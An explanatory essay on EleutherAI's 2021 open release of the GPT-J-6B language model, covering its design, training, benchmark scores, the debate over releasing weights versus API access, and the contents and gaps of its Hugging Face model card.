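# EleutherAI's GPT-J-6B: Its 2021 Open Release and Its Model Card

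## What GPT-J-6B is and how it was released in June 2021

GPT-J-6B is a language model with six billion parameters. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released it in June 2021 with help from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that works openly on the chat platform Discord. Anyone could download the model for free, run it, change it and use it commercially. Its test scores came close to those of a similar-sized model from OpenAI, the company behind the GPT series. OpenAI let customers use that model only over the internet.

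GPT-J predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, and a program picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. GPT-J is a base model, meaning that Wang trained it to predict the next token and did not train it further to follow instructions or refuse requests. If a person types in a question, the model may answer it, but may just as well produce more questions, because people also write lists of questions.

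The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model on their own machine, study its internals, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. The developer cannot take the file back. With API access, the user instead sends text to the owner's servers and gets text in return, and the owner can monitor the traffic, limit it or cut it off. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls a model "open weights" if anyone can download and run it, and "open source" only if the training data and code are also released. GPT-J meets the stricter definition, since EleutherAI had already published the training data and Wang published the code.

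### What OpenAI had done with GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI had handled its two previous models more cautiously. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model for misleading news, impersonation and spam. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce and publish the model themselves, but it wanted to allow time for a discussion. It first released a version with 117 million parameters, then one with 345 million in May (355 million according to its later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019)), then one with 774 million. The full model followed about nine months after the announcement. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners at the Middlebury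 Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model, private and in June 2020 opened an API to approved customers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, models this large were too expensive for most organisations to run, and an API let the company respond to misuse. It reviewed each application before launch and promised to end access for harassment, spam and similar uses. By September it had received tens of thousands of requests for access and had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft.

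### EleutherAI and the people behind GPT-J

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI on Discord in July 2020 to build a public copy of GPT-3. They first called it LibreAI, and the later name comes from the Greek for liberty. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group had no formal membership, but it had computing power because Leahy had access to TPUs, the chips Google designs for machine learning, through Google's TPU Research Cloud. VentureBeat described the programme as supporting projects on the expectation that they share their code and models.

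According to the group's own history, EleutherAI (2021), GPT-J came about almost as a side project. On New Year's Day 2021, members published a paper on the Pile, their 825 GiB text collection. In March they released two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. A global shortage of graphics cards then held up their larger effort, GPT-NeoX, and while they waited they used spare TPUs to train a mid-sized model, GPT-J.

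The phrase "EleutherAI's GPT-J" only loosely describes who made the model. In his release post of 4 June 2021, Komatsuzaki credited Wang with writing the code and the demonstration notebook, building part of the API and running the experiments. Komatsuzaki proposed the project, drew up the plan and the model's configuration, and advised Wang. In the acknowledgements, he credited EleutherAI with "general assistance" and also named several of its members. Gao ran the tests on the comparison models, and Janko Prester and Laurence Golding worked on the web demo.

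Jack Clark, a co-author of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, found it "quite mysterious" that Google was supplying computing for such replications without really acknowledging it. In *Import AI 253*, Clark (2021) wondered whether Google's policy was to let language models proliferate, and noted that EleutherAI had at least published its reasoning.

### The design

Training a model of this size takes more memory than one TPU chip has, so Wang wrote Mesh Transformer JAX, a library built on Google's JAX software for numerical computing. It splits the large matrices inside each layer across chips, which compute in parallel and combine their results over the fast links between them. In the code repository's README, Wang put the practical limit on model size at about 20 billion parameters.

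Komatsuzaki based GPT-J's design on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. OpenAI had never released that model, but it had published the dimensions in its GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The GPT-J column below follows *GPT-J 6B*, the model card (a document describing the model) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

| | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 32 |
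| Model dimension | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Attention heads | 16 of 256 | 32 of 128 |
| Position information | Rotary | Learned |
| Attention and feedforward | In parallel | In series |
| Training tokens | 402 billion | 300 billion |
| Training operations | 1.5 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²² |

GPT-J-6B is a transformer. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and passes that list through 28 layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. The model can take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 English words. Each layer has about 12 × 4,096² parameters, or 201 million, so the 28 layers have 5.64 billion. The tables that convert tokens to numbers and back add 0.41 billion, for the total of 6.05 billion given on the model card.

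Most of the changes from GPT-3 were about speed. An attention block divides its work among "heads", each with its own share of the 4,096 numbers. Komatsuzaki halved the number of heads and doubled their size, which noticeably raised throughput with little loss in performance. GPT-3 alternates ordinary attention layers with sparse ones that skip some token pairs. GPT-J has only ordinary layers, because at this scale the saving from sparse ones would not have justified the complexity. GPT-J is the smaller of the two models because it has four fewer layers, a change for which Komatsuzaki gave no reason.

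Running the two blocks in parallel was also a way to save time. GPT-3 computes attention, adds the result to its input, and hands the sum to the feedforward block. In GPT-J both blocks receive the same input x, and the layer's output is

x + Attn(LN(x)) + FF(LN(x)),

where LN is a step that rescales the numbers. Each addition in the serial design forces the chips to pool their partial results, once on the way forward through the network and once on the way back. With one addition instead of two, they pool half as often. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, put the gain in Wang's library at 15% more throughput. They saw no clear penalty in how well the model learned, though that comparison covered only early training.

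GPT-J uses rotary position embeddings to improve quality, though Komatsuzaki claimed only "slightly better performance" for the method. Attention scores a pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers together, a calculation that doesn't by itself account for the tokens' positions in the text. GPT-3 adds a learned list of numbers for each position. The rotary method instead treats the numbers in pairs, as points on a plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For tokens at positions m and n, the rotations partly cancel when the lists are multiplied, and what remains depends on m − n, the distance between them. GPT-J rotates only 64 of the 256 numbers in each attention head. Black and colleagues, who copied this choice, found in early experiments that rotating a quarter of the numbers gave the best balance between performance and the amount of computation.

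### What it took to train and to run

According to the card, training ran for 402 billion tokens over 383,500 steps, or about 1.05 million tokens a step (512 passages of 2,048 tokens). A standard estimate of the computation is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and about four to work out how to correct the weights. For 6.05 billion parameters and 402 billion tokens, that gives 1.46 × 10²² operations, which rounds to the card's figure. By this estimate, GPT-J used roughly a fifth more computation than its GPT-3 counterpart.

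Komatsuzaki measured a training speed of 151,000 tokens a second on the TPU v3-256, the block of Google hardware that Wang used. At that rate, training on 402 billion tokens takes 31 days nonstop, in line with the "roughly five weeks" in the post. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo had trained at 148,000 tokens a second on the same hardware, so the new code trained a model more than twice as large at about the same speed.

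Running the finished model took far less hardware than training it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill about 12 GB. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* reported that Komatsuzaki told a Twitter user that any hardware with "a bit more than 12GB of memory" would work in principle. Hugging Face's *GPT-J* documentation recommends a graphics card with 16 GB, which a well-equipped hobbyist could own in 2021. At four bytes per parameter the size doubles, which matches the 24.3 GB weights file on Hugging Face.

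Fine-tuning was harder because the usual method stores four values for each of the model's parameters. At four bytes per value, that takes close to 100 GB of memory, not counting the data. Komatsuzaki recommended using at least a TPU v3-8, a much smaller block of the same hardware. Wang later said fine-tuning on a v3-8 ran at about 5,000 tokens a second, fast enough to process 100 million tokens in under six hours.

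### How it scored

The card compares models on four zero-shot tests, meaning that the prompts contain no worked examples. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. In Winogrande, it identifies what an ambiguous word refers to. In HellaSwag, it chooses the continuation of a scene that makes sense, and in PIQA, it chooses which of two ways of doing a physical task would work. Curie, in the table below, was one of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI sold through its API.

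| Test | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3 6.7B | Curie | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 62.2% | 69.7% | 70.3% | 69.3% | 76.2% |
| Winogrande | 56.5% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.4% | 68.5% | 78.9% |
| PIQA | 73.0% | 76.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 81.0% |

GPT-J was level with the 6.7B GPT-3 on the first two tests and slightly behind on the others. The card warns against reading too much into this. The 6.7B figures are OpenAI's own, while EleutherAI's testing software produced GPT-J's, and small differences in how a test is set up can shift a score. Curie makes for a cleaner comparison because Gao ran it through the same software, and against Curie the shortfall on HellaSwag grows to 2.4 points. OpenAI had not confirmed Curie's size, however; Black and colleagues put it at 6.7 billion. Contamination is harder to correct for. Nobody had removed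 the test questions from the Pile, and OpenAI had failed to remove some of them from GPT-3's training data, so either model may have seen answers in advance. (The card also has a slip: it gives random guessing on PIQA as 25%, but with two options it is 50%.)

In the samples in Komatsuzaki's post, GPT-J got a run of additions and subtractions right but also wrote that geese can fly at 1,000 miles per hour. When asked to prove that every cyclic group is abelian, an easy exercise in first-year algebra, it wrote an incoherent argument in the style of a proof, and Komatsuzaki wrote of "a huge gap with human-level accuracy". VentureBeat nonetheless reported that GPT-J could prove simple theorems, and used this one as its example.

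All this was the state of things in 2021: by December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it trailed the best proprietary models by 93 days on the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### The release

Wang announced the model to the EleutherAI server with a set of links. One led to the code on GitHub, where the weights were also available in two forms. The 9 GB download was for running the model and was presumably compressed, since it was smaller than 12 GB. The 61 GB download included the extra data needed to resume training. Another link opened a notebook that ran the model on Google's servers from a browser. A public web page also let anyone type a prompt and wait up to a minute for the continuation.

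Wang and Komatsuzaki released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that allows commercial use and modification. It requires anyone who redistributes the work to keep the licence text and notices, and it places no limits on what the work is used for.

The package contained almost nothing about risk. A copy of the README from before mid-July 2021 contains links, acknowledgements, the licence, the model's dimensions, its scores and instructions for the code. It has no section on intended use and no warning that the model might produce false or offensive text. Its only cautions are about how comparable the scores are. A later version, preserved in ecosyste.ms' *mesh-transformer-jax* entry, adds a fine-tuning guide and a note about software versions that cause "cryptic xmap errors", but no warning about the model's output. OpenAI had published a model card on GitHub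 alongside GPT-2's weights in 2019. GPT-J's card appeared on Hugging Face, where the commit history shows that EleutherAI members created the page and uploaded the weights on 5 August, two months after the release.

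## The 2021 arguments for and against releasing the weights

EleutherAI discussed the risks of release in a separate blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021). InfoQ credited the post to Connor Leahy, as did Black and colleagues in their reference list, but it refers to Leahy in the third person and uses "we" for the group. The post defends EleutherAI's plan to build an open model on the scale of GPT-3 and does not mention GPT-J, which is less than 4% of that size. A model that small would presumably do less harm if misused, but researchers would also learn less from it.

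### EleutherAI's reasons

EleutherAI's first argument for release was that it would help safety research. It took seriously the possibility that the first AI system to transform society would be a scaled-up transformer with no radically new idea in its design. If so, researchers could learn about the dangerous system by studying its weaker predecessors, provided they had access to them. Interpretability research, which studies how a network's internal workings produce its output, needs the weights, and OpenAI's API returned only text. Small models could not fully replace large ones in this research because some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only at scale.

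GPT-3 had existed for a year by then, and EleutherAI took the absence of any catastrophe as good evidence that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". In its view, this left time to study them before more dangerous ones arrived. By the same reasoning, EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be able to do. A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and EleutherAI did not say where between the two it would stop.

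A year without a catastrophe is decent evidence that GPT-3 would not run out of control, but much weaker evidence about misuse, because OpenAI had controlled how people could use the model that year.

The API did allow some safety research. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, used OpenAI's academic access programme to test how well GPT-3 wrote extremist text. But the programme started with very few researchers, and OpenAI prioritised work on fairness and representation. Outsiders could not examine the model's internals. This lack of access was EleutherAI's best argument for releasing weights. By 2022, Black and colleagues listed seven papers that public weights had made possible, though at least one predated all of EleutherAI's models.

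EleutherAI also argued that withholding the weights came too late. It believed OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by publishing the paper, which showed how simple it was to build such a model. After that, anyone with enough money could build one, since performance rises predictably as developers add parameters and computation. EleutherAI listed six large models that other organisations had already built, including Google's Switch Transformer and China's Wudao 2.0, and cited an OpenAI estimate of a six-month lead at best.

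That estimate probably came from *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), which summarizes an October 2020 workshop. The figure of six to nine months in that paper came from unnamed participants in a discussion, so it was not OpenAI's own forecast. EleutherAI also showed no calculation behind the 99% figure.

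EleutherAI also guessed that the damage would be heavy-tailed, with the top 1% of dangerous actors causing more than 99% of it. If those actors can pay for their own models, withholding the weights stops only people who would have done little harm.

EleutherAI's last argument concerned disinformation. "Security through obscurity is not security," it wrote. It argued that language models were only the latest tool for attacking a society's ability to work out what is true, and that troll farms and social media algorithms already did this cheaply. Restricting the models would not remove that weakness, so it was better to study the attacks and develop countermeasures. EleutherAI compared language models to a "Photoshop for text" and noted that nobody had solved the problem of faked photographs by banning Photoshop. It thought API access had much in common with security theatre, since a company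 could put a model behind a paid service at little cost and claim to have contributed to safety.

Leahy had made a similar point to VentureBeat in early 2021, when he said that anyone who wanted extremist content would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the workshop participants disagreed about whether human labour was cheaper than a model, and agreed only that someone should measure it.

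### The case for keeping the weights private

The simplest objection is that a developer cannot reverse a release, which was part of OpenAI's earlier case for its API. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues repeated the point in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), writing that there is no "undo" function.

Releasing the weights also ends monitoring. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described an alternative called arm's-length use, in which the developer restricts what people can do with the system and prevents them from modifying it to get around the restrictions. This works best when the model stays on the developer's servers. Monitoring also taught OpenAI about misuse, which it reported after two years of running the API had often taken different forms from the ones it had feared most. Nobody can compile such a record for a model that people run on their own machines.

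Other proposals fell between an API and a free download. A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes staged release, API access and downloadable weights as points on a gradient. A neutral board could have met much of EleutherAI's demand for research access, but none existed in June 2021.

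Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the published knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Different parts of a publication help different people, and weights especially help those who cannot afford to train a model.

In 2019, McGuffie and Newhouse's centre spent 10 to 12 hours fine-tuning GPT-2 on the manifestos of mass shooters, and the resulting model could write only in the style of a manifesto. When asked neutrally, GPT-3 described the QAnon conspiracy theory accurately, but three sample questions and answers in the prompt were enough to make it answer as a believer. McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about "unregulated copycat technology". They were reassured only that hosting GPT-3 took the resources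 of a large company. GPT-J ran on a single graphics card, although it was also a far smaller model than the full GPT-3.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, had rejected the Photoshop comparison in 2019, in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He was replying to *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay on the same site that called withholding GPT-2 unnecessary for safety. Zelikman mainly feared astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. Someone had flooded a US regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, which were detected because their wording was nearly identical, and a language model could vary the wording with almost no effort. He argued that people can learn to distrust photographs because photographs mostly back up what someone has said or written, but that distrusting text itself is much harder. He considered adaptations such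 as ending anonymity, listening only to people one already trusts, or writing at greater length, and concluded that each had serious drawbacks or would work only temporarily.

Shevlane and Dafoe traced the slogan about obscurity to computer security, where it makes sense. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Social weaknesses are harder to fix. Criminals who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of openness, so their conclusion is not a complete argument against release.

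Bias was another worry, since GPT-3 had learned racial, gender and religious prejudices from its training data. Tamkin and colleagues recorded a list of possible remedies, including output filters, but no one thought any of them was a cure. A company can apply a filter to everyone who uses its API, whereas each person who downloads a model decides whether to use one. But some participants doubted that companies like OpenAI had the standing to make such decisions for society. EleutherAI told VentureBeat that it had left some datasets out of the Pile because of bias, and Leahy hoped that academics would investigate the problem once they had access to the models.

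VentureBeat also asked about energy use. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, included the carbon footprint of large models and its effect on marginalised communities among the risks it described. The paper reportedly contributed to Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru. Leahy called the environmental argument a "red herring" and said that training took much less energy than a single transatlantic flight. If he meant one passenger's share, EleutherAI's later figures suggest otherwise. Black and colleagues estimated that GPT-NeoX-20B, its next large model, caused about 32 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, which they equated with 35 return flights between New York and San Francisco. But the environmental argument is an objection to training models, and releasing a trained model may save other people from training their own.

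The remaining objection was about precedent. Zelikman did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous, and he conceded that a copy would probably appear within months. He wanted researchers to practise restraint on a low-stakes model before they needed it for a high-stakes one. Leahy had once acted on similar grounds. As a student in Munich in 2019, he trained a copy of GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* records. After the copy turned out to be weak, he still wrote in an *Addendum* that releasing it would undermine his message.

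Shevlane and Dafoe turned the concern into a rule that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and should not excuse themselves on the grounds that someone else will publish anyway. That rule does not answer EleutherAI's main argument that the worst actors can build a model even if nobody publishes one. EleutherAI did not treat GPT-J as a precedent for every future model. It had its quadrillion-parameter limit, and Black and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their case for release "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances".

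Clark responded mildly, writing that he might not agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments but that "it feels good that these arguments are legible". He took the release as a sign of a "multi-polar AI world", in which more and more groups would follow their own strategies. He complained instead about Google's silence on its own policy.

### How much harm release adds

Much of this dispute depends on who does the damage. EleutherAI believed that the top 1% of dangerous actors cause more than 99% of it. If so, and if all of them could build their own models, release would affect less than 1% of the damage. If they cause only half, release could affect up to the other half. EleutherAI offered no evidence for its figure, and Shevlane and Dafoe had already warned against looking only at the most capable wrongdoers.

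EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous actors are the ones most able to train a model. This is plausible for governments but much less so for the violent extremists in McGuffie and Newhouse. Such people may be very dangerous without any machine learning skills or computing budget, and a free download matters most to them.

OpenAI watched online forums for signs that GPT-2 was being misused. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reported that those who discussed misusing the model showed little technical understanding, and concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was not as immediate as OpenAI had thought. It also warned that an easy public interface could change this, as had happened with an app for making fake videos and a tool for knocking websites offline. GPT-J's web demo was an interface of that kind.

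Two of EleutherAI's claims are hard to reconcile. It wrote that if volunteers with donated computing could build a model like GPT-3, "then just about anyone can". Yet it also wanted to release one to help "low-resource researchers", who evidently could not build their own. The claims are compatible if "anyone" means anyone with funding or a generous sponsor. But that leaves a large group of people who can run a model but not train one, including spammers as well as graduate students. Black and colleagues expected their release to benefit mainly people with less funding and infrastructure, and there is no obvious reason why only researchers among them would benefit. EleutherAI could promise large benefits and little added harm only if poorly funded wrongdoers were few or ineffective. They may well have been, but the ease of building a model has no bearing on that.

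"Just about anyone" was an exaggeration. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI when he made his copy of GPT-2, and he matched his code to the paper as closely as he could, but his model performed much worse. The *Addendum* gives it a score of 109 on the LAMBADA test, against 8.6 for the original (lower is better). He blamed differences in the training setup. EleutherAI had not built a model of GPT-3's size by June 2021, and the one it released in February 2022 had only 20 billion parameters.

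### How much time withholding buys

Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, later studied how GPT-3-like models spread. He found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up other developers, which supports EleutherAI's claim that the GPT-3 paper revealed the main secret. Google and DeepMind seem to have lagged mostly because they didn't realise how useful such models were.

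Cottier also estimated how much OpenAI's secrecy had slowed EleutherAI down. If OpenAI had published the code for training GPT-3, he thought, GPT-NeoX-20B would have appeared about two months earlier, with a 90% interval of one to six months. He estimated that lacking a large enough dataset, and code to prepare one, delayed the model by about four weeks, with an interval of one to ten weeks. If the two delays add up, they total about three months of a 14-month project. Meta had more experienced staff, and Cottier estimated that published code would have saved only two weeks on its OPT-175B model. These are one researcher's best guesses, but even the upper ends of his intervals for EleutherAI are under a year.

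Those figures cover code and data. Withholding weights has a different effect, because a group that cannot afford to train a model can't make up for missing weights with a few more weeks of work. It has to wait until training becomes cheap or someone else publishes weights. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that the cost of training a model of GPT-2's class had fallen to about $20. For models of GPT-3's full size, the wait lasted about two years, until Meta gave researchers the weights of OPT-175B in May 2022. For the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, GPT-J ended the wait after about one year.

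Releasing weights probably did little to speed up the leading laboratories. Black and colleagues argued that those laboratories already had better models, and Cottier came to the same view. Releasing weights instead saved time for people who were further behind.

Cottier found that access to computing power was the main obstacle to building GPT-3-like models, and that sponsorship of computing sped up their development more than open-source tools did. EleutherAI depended on sponsors throughout. Besides Google, these included the cloud company CoreWeave, which offered hardware for the larger project in exchange for an open model that its customers could use, according to VentureBeat. Clark therefore had good reason to ask about Google, which could have stopped GPT-J by declining to lend the chips, whereas OpenAI could delay EleutherAI by only a few months by keeping its code private.

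## What the model card of August 2021 told users

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card as a standard format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They asked developers to describe the intended uses and users, name out-of-scope uses, and give details of the training data, the tests and any ethical concerns. They also wanted scores broken down by group, for example by age or skin type, because a good average can hide poor results for some people. The format was voluntary, and developers could fill in as much of it as they liked.

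Stella Biderman, a co-author of the paper on the Pile, created GPT-J's model card, *GPT-J 6B*, on 5 August 2021. The first version was plainly a draft. It had the word "number" in place of the counts of training tokens and steps, the warning about accuracy was garbled, and two other warnings called the model GPT-Neo. EleutherAI had used much of the same wording on its card for GPT-Neo 2.7B, including the sample output, a sentence about "new software packages for each of its major clients". The sample code produces different text on every run, so the sample output on GPT-J's card almost certainly came from the older model.

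Eric Hallahan, who also helped convert the model for Hugging Face's software, rewrote the card, *GPT-J 6B*, the next day. He filled in the numbers, corrected the names and added a blunt warning: "Never depend upon GPT-J to produce factually accurate output."

Hallahan's warnings then stood for almost 20 months. The edit history of *GPT-J 6B* shows a few changes to the page in that time, the last of which, in October 2022, only corrected the name of the dataset. Cards for other versions of the model confirm the wording. KoboldAI's *GPT-J-6B-Janeway* (2022), a version fine-tuned on about 2,210 mostly science fiction and fantasy ebooks, repeats the warnings word for word. BERTIN Project's *BERTIN GPT-J-6B* (2022), a Spanish version, adapts them with few changes. EleutherAI rewrote the section on use on 29 March 2023 but kept the warnings.

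### The warnings

The introduction to "Intended Use and Limitations" was two sentences long. According to the first, GPT-J had learned a representation of English that people could use to "extract features useful for downstream tasks". To do this, a user runs text through the model and passes the numbers it computes along the way to another program, such as a spam filter. The second described GPT-J as best at generating text from a prompt. Neither gave guidance on who should use the model or for what.

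The warnings came under the subheading "Limitations and Biases", and the first was about accuracy. Hallahan reminded users that the most likely next token often doesn't make the text accurate. For example, if people repeat a myth more often than they correct it, the myth is the more likely continuation. The prompt also matters, because the most likely text after the opening lines of a conspiracy theorist's blog post is more conspiracy theory.

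The next warning was that the Pile contains "profanity, lewd, and otherwise abrasive language", so GPT-J might produce "socially unacceptable text", depending on the use. The use matters because swearing that suits a crime novel would be out of place in a homework helper. But users had to decide for themselves what was acceptable, without information on how often GPT-J would produce such text.

Hallahan also cautioned that it was hard to predict how GPT-J would respond to a given prompt, and that offensive content "may occur without warning". He recommended that a human "curate or filter" the output before releasing it, to remove undesirable content and improve quality.

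This advice suits a writer who generates ten passages and publishes the best one. It is much harder to follow with a chatbot, which has to answer people immediately. A chatbot developer would need an automatic filter, which the card didn't include or recommend.

### What the card left out

A complete copy of *GPT-J 6B* from before the 2023 rewrite has no clause limiting the model to research and no list of out-of-scope uses. The Apache 2.0 licence allowed commercial use, so a company could put the unmodified model into a product. The card recommended checking the output, but neither it nor the licence required this.

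OpenAI's 2019 card for GPT-2 had gone further. In a section on out-of-scope uses, OpenAI declined to support any use that required the text to be true. It also advised against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployer had first studied the relevant biases. Hallahan made much the same point about truth with "never depend", but his card had no equivalent advice on deployment.

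The card also did not mention deliberate misuse. The argument over releasing weights had been largely about spam, propaganda and extremist text, but every warning on the card was about accidents, in which a well-meaning user gets a false or offensive answer. A warning about misuse would probably not have deterred spammers, but it might have helped a business building a public writing tool understand how its own customers could abuse the model.

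The model card also did not mention memorisation, where a model reproduces passages of its training text word for word. It therefore did not warn users that GPT-J's output might contain someone else's copyrighted work or personal information.

The evaluation table compared GPT-J with 15 other models on four tests, all of which measured capability. It included no tests of toxicity, bias or truthfulness, and no scores broken down by group. Some such tests already existed. In 2020, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had published RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. A model continues the openings, and an automatic classifier scores the results for toxicity. In 2022, Stanford's HELM project included GPT-J among the 30 models it evaluated for toxicity and bias as well as accuracy.

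### The analysis of the Pile

For more detail on bias, Hallahan and Biderman referred users to Sections 5 and 6 of *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). Section 5 is mostly about other topics, such as document length and the number of bytes per token. The relevant material is in Section 6, which covers profanity in the data and associations with gender, religion and race.

In its paper on the Pile, GPT-J's training dataset, EleutherAI said it was better to "*document* rather than *eliminate*" troubling material, because text that is unsuitable for one application may be useful in another. It did, however, leave out several datasets. The paper also said that nobody who had built a dataset for very large language models had seriously documented it before. OpenAI had discussed the ethics of GPT-3 as a model but not of the text it was trained on. GPT-J's users therefore had far more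 information about their model's training data than OpenAI's customers did.

Gao and colleagues ran the Pile's English text through an automatic profanity checker, which its developer had trained on lists of swear words and on toxic comments from Wikipedia. For each of the Pile's 22 components, they calculated the percentage of words that the checker flagged. By this measure, most components and the Pile as a whole were less profane than Pile-CC, the part taken from a general crawl of the web, although the card's warning could give the impression that the Pile was unusually profane.

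The measure is crude. Gao and colleagues restricted the analysis to English because the checker flags the German word "die", a form of "the". A word-by-word count also misses insults made up of inoffensive words. They ran a second analysis on whole sentences to partly account for context.

The bias analysis relied on co-occurrence, or how often words appear in the same sentence. For gender, Gao and colleagues took the rate at which each adjective or adverb appeared with "he" and subtracted its rate with "she". They weighted the difference by the square root of the word's frequency so that rare words did not dominate. They also averaged the sentiment, or emotional tone, of the words that appeared near each term.

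| Category | Words with strong associations | Average sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | "he": military, criminal, offensive; "she": little, married, sexual, happy | No significant difference |
| Religion | "muslim": radical; "atheist": rational, religious | Highest for "Buddhist", then "Hindu", "Christian", "Atheist", "Muslim"; lowest for "Jew" |
| Race | "black": unarmed, civil, criminal, scary | Highest for "hispanic/latino", then narrowly "asian", then "white"; lowest for "black", at −0.15 |

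For race, Gao and colleagues searched for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", because "black" and "white" on their own often have nothing to do with race. Average sentiment was negative for every racial group. They thought this was probably because such phrases tend to appear in contexts like news reports describing a suspect.

Co-occurrence counts don't show whether a text expresses prejudice or discusses it. "Unarmed" probably ranks high for "black" because of reporting on police shootings, much of it sympathetic to the victims. Gao and colleagues pointed out that "religious" often appears with "atheist" because people discuss the two together. They also suggested that the low score for "Jew" may reflect the word's history as an insult. A model trained to predict text will tend to learn all of these associations, whatever their cause.

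These findings describe the data. Gao and colleagues wanted to help people decide which components to train on, and they explicitly did not set out to measure the biases of any one model. Someone who downloaded GPT-J could no longer choose those components and needed to know how often the finished model produced slurs or stereotypes. The Pile paper did not provide that information.

### Language, consent and Books3

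The 2023 version of *GPT-J 6B* describes the Pile as an "English-language only dataset", which is not quite right. Gao and colleagues estimated with a language-identification program that the Pile was 97.4% English, though they called the estimate rough because such programs often misidentify rare languages. They had concentrated on English without filtering out other languages, and included the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages. If the remaining 2.6% applied equally to the training tokens, GPT-J was trained on about ten billion tokens of other languages. The card's advice against using GPT-J for translation was still sensible, because ten billion tokens spread over many languages leaves very little for each.

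Section 6 of the paper also covers consent. Gao and colleagues wrote that developers typically have no legal duty to ask authors before training a model on their work, though many people believe they have a moral one. Much of the Pile came from sources that had expressly agreed to wider distribution and research use. The paper discusses US law in Section 7.1, which is outside the part that the card recommended.

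Books3 was the most contentious component. Shawn Presser, one of the paper's co-authors, had made it available from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for ebooks. The Pile's builders wanted books because they help a model learn to tell coherent stories and keep track of long passages. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), a standardized description of the dataset, counts 196,640 books in Books3, out of about 211 million documents in the Pile. Because books are long, Books3 takes up 101 of the Pile's 825 GiB. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used copyright complaints to have copies of Books3 taken down. The official download of the Pile also went offline, although unofficial copies still circulate.

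Gao and colleagues had promised the datasheet in their paper, but it came out five months after GPT-J's card. When EleutherAI rewrote the card in 2023, it did not add a link to the datasheet.

### How GPT-J measured up

Within weeks, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested the warning about accuracy. It contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-2, a model based on Google's T5, and the GPT-Neo family, with GPT-J as its largest member.

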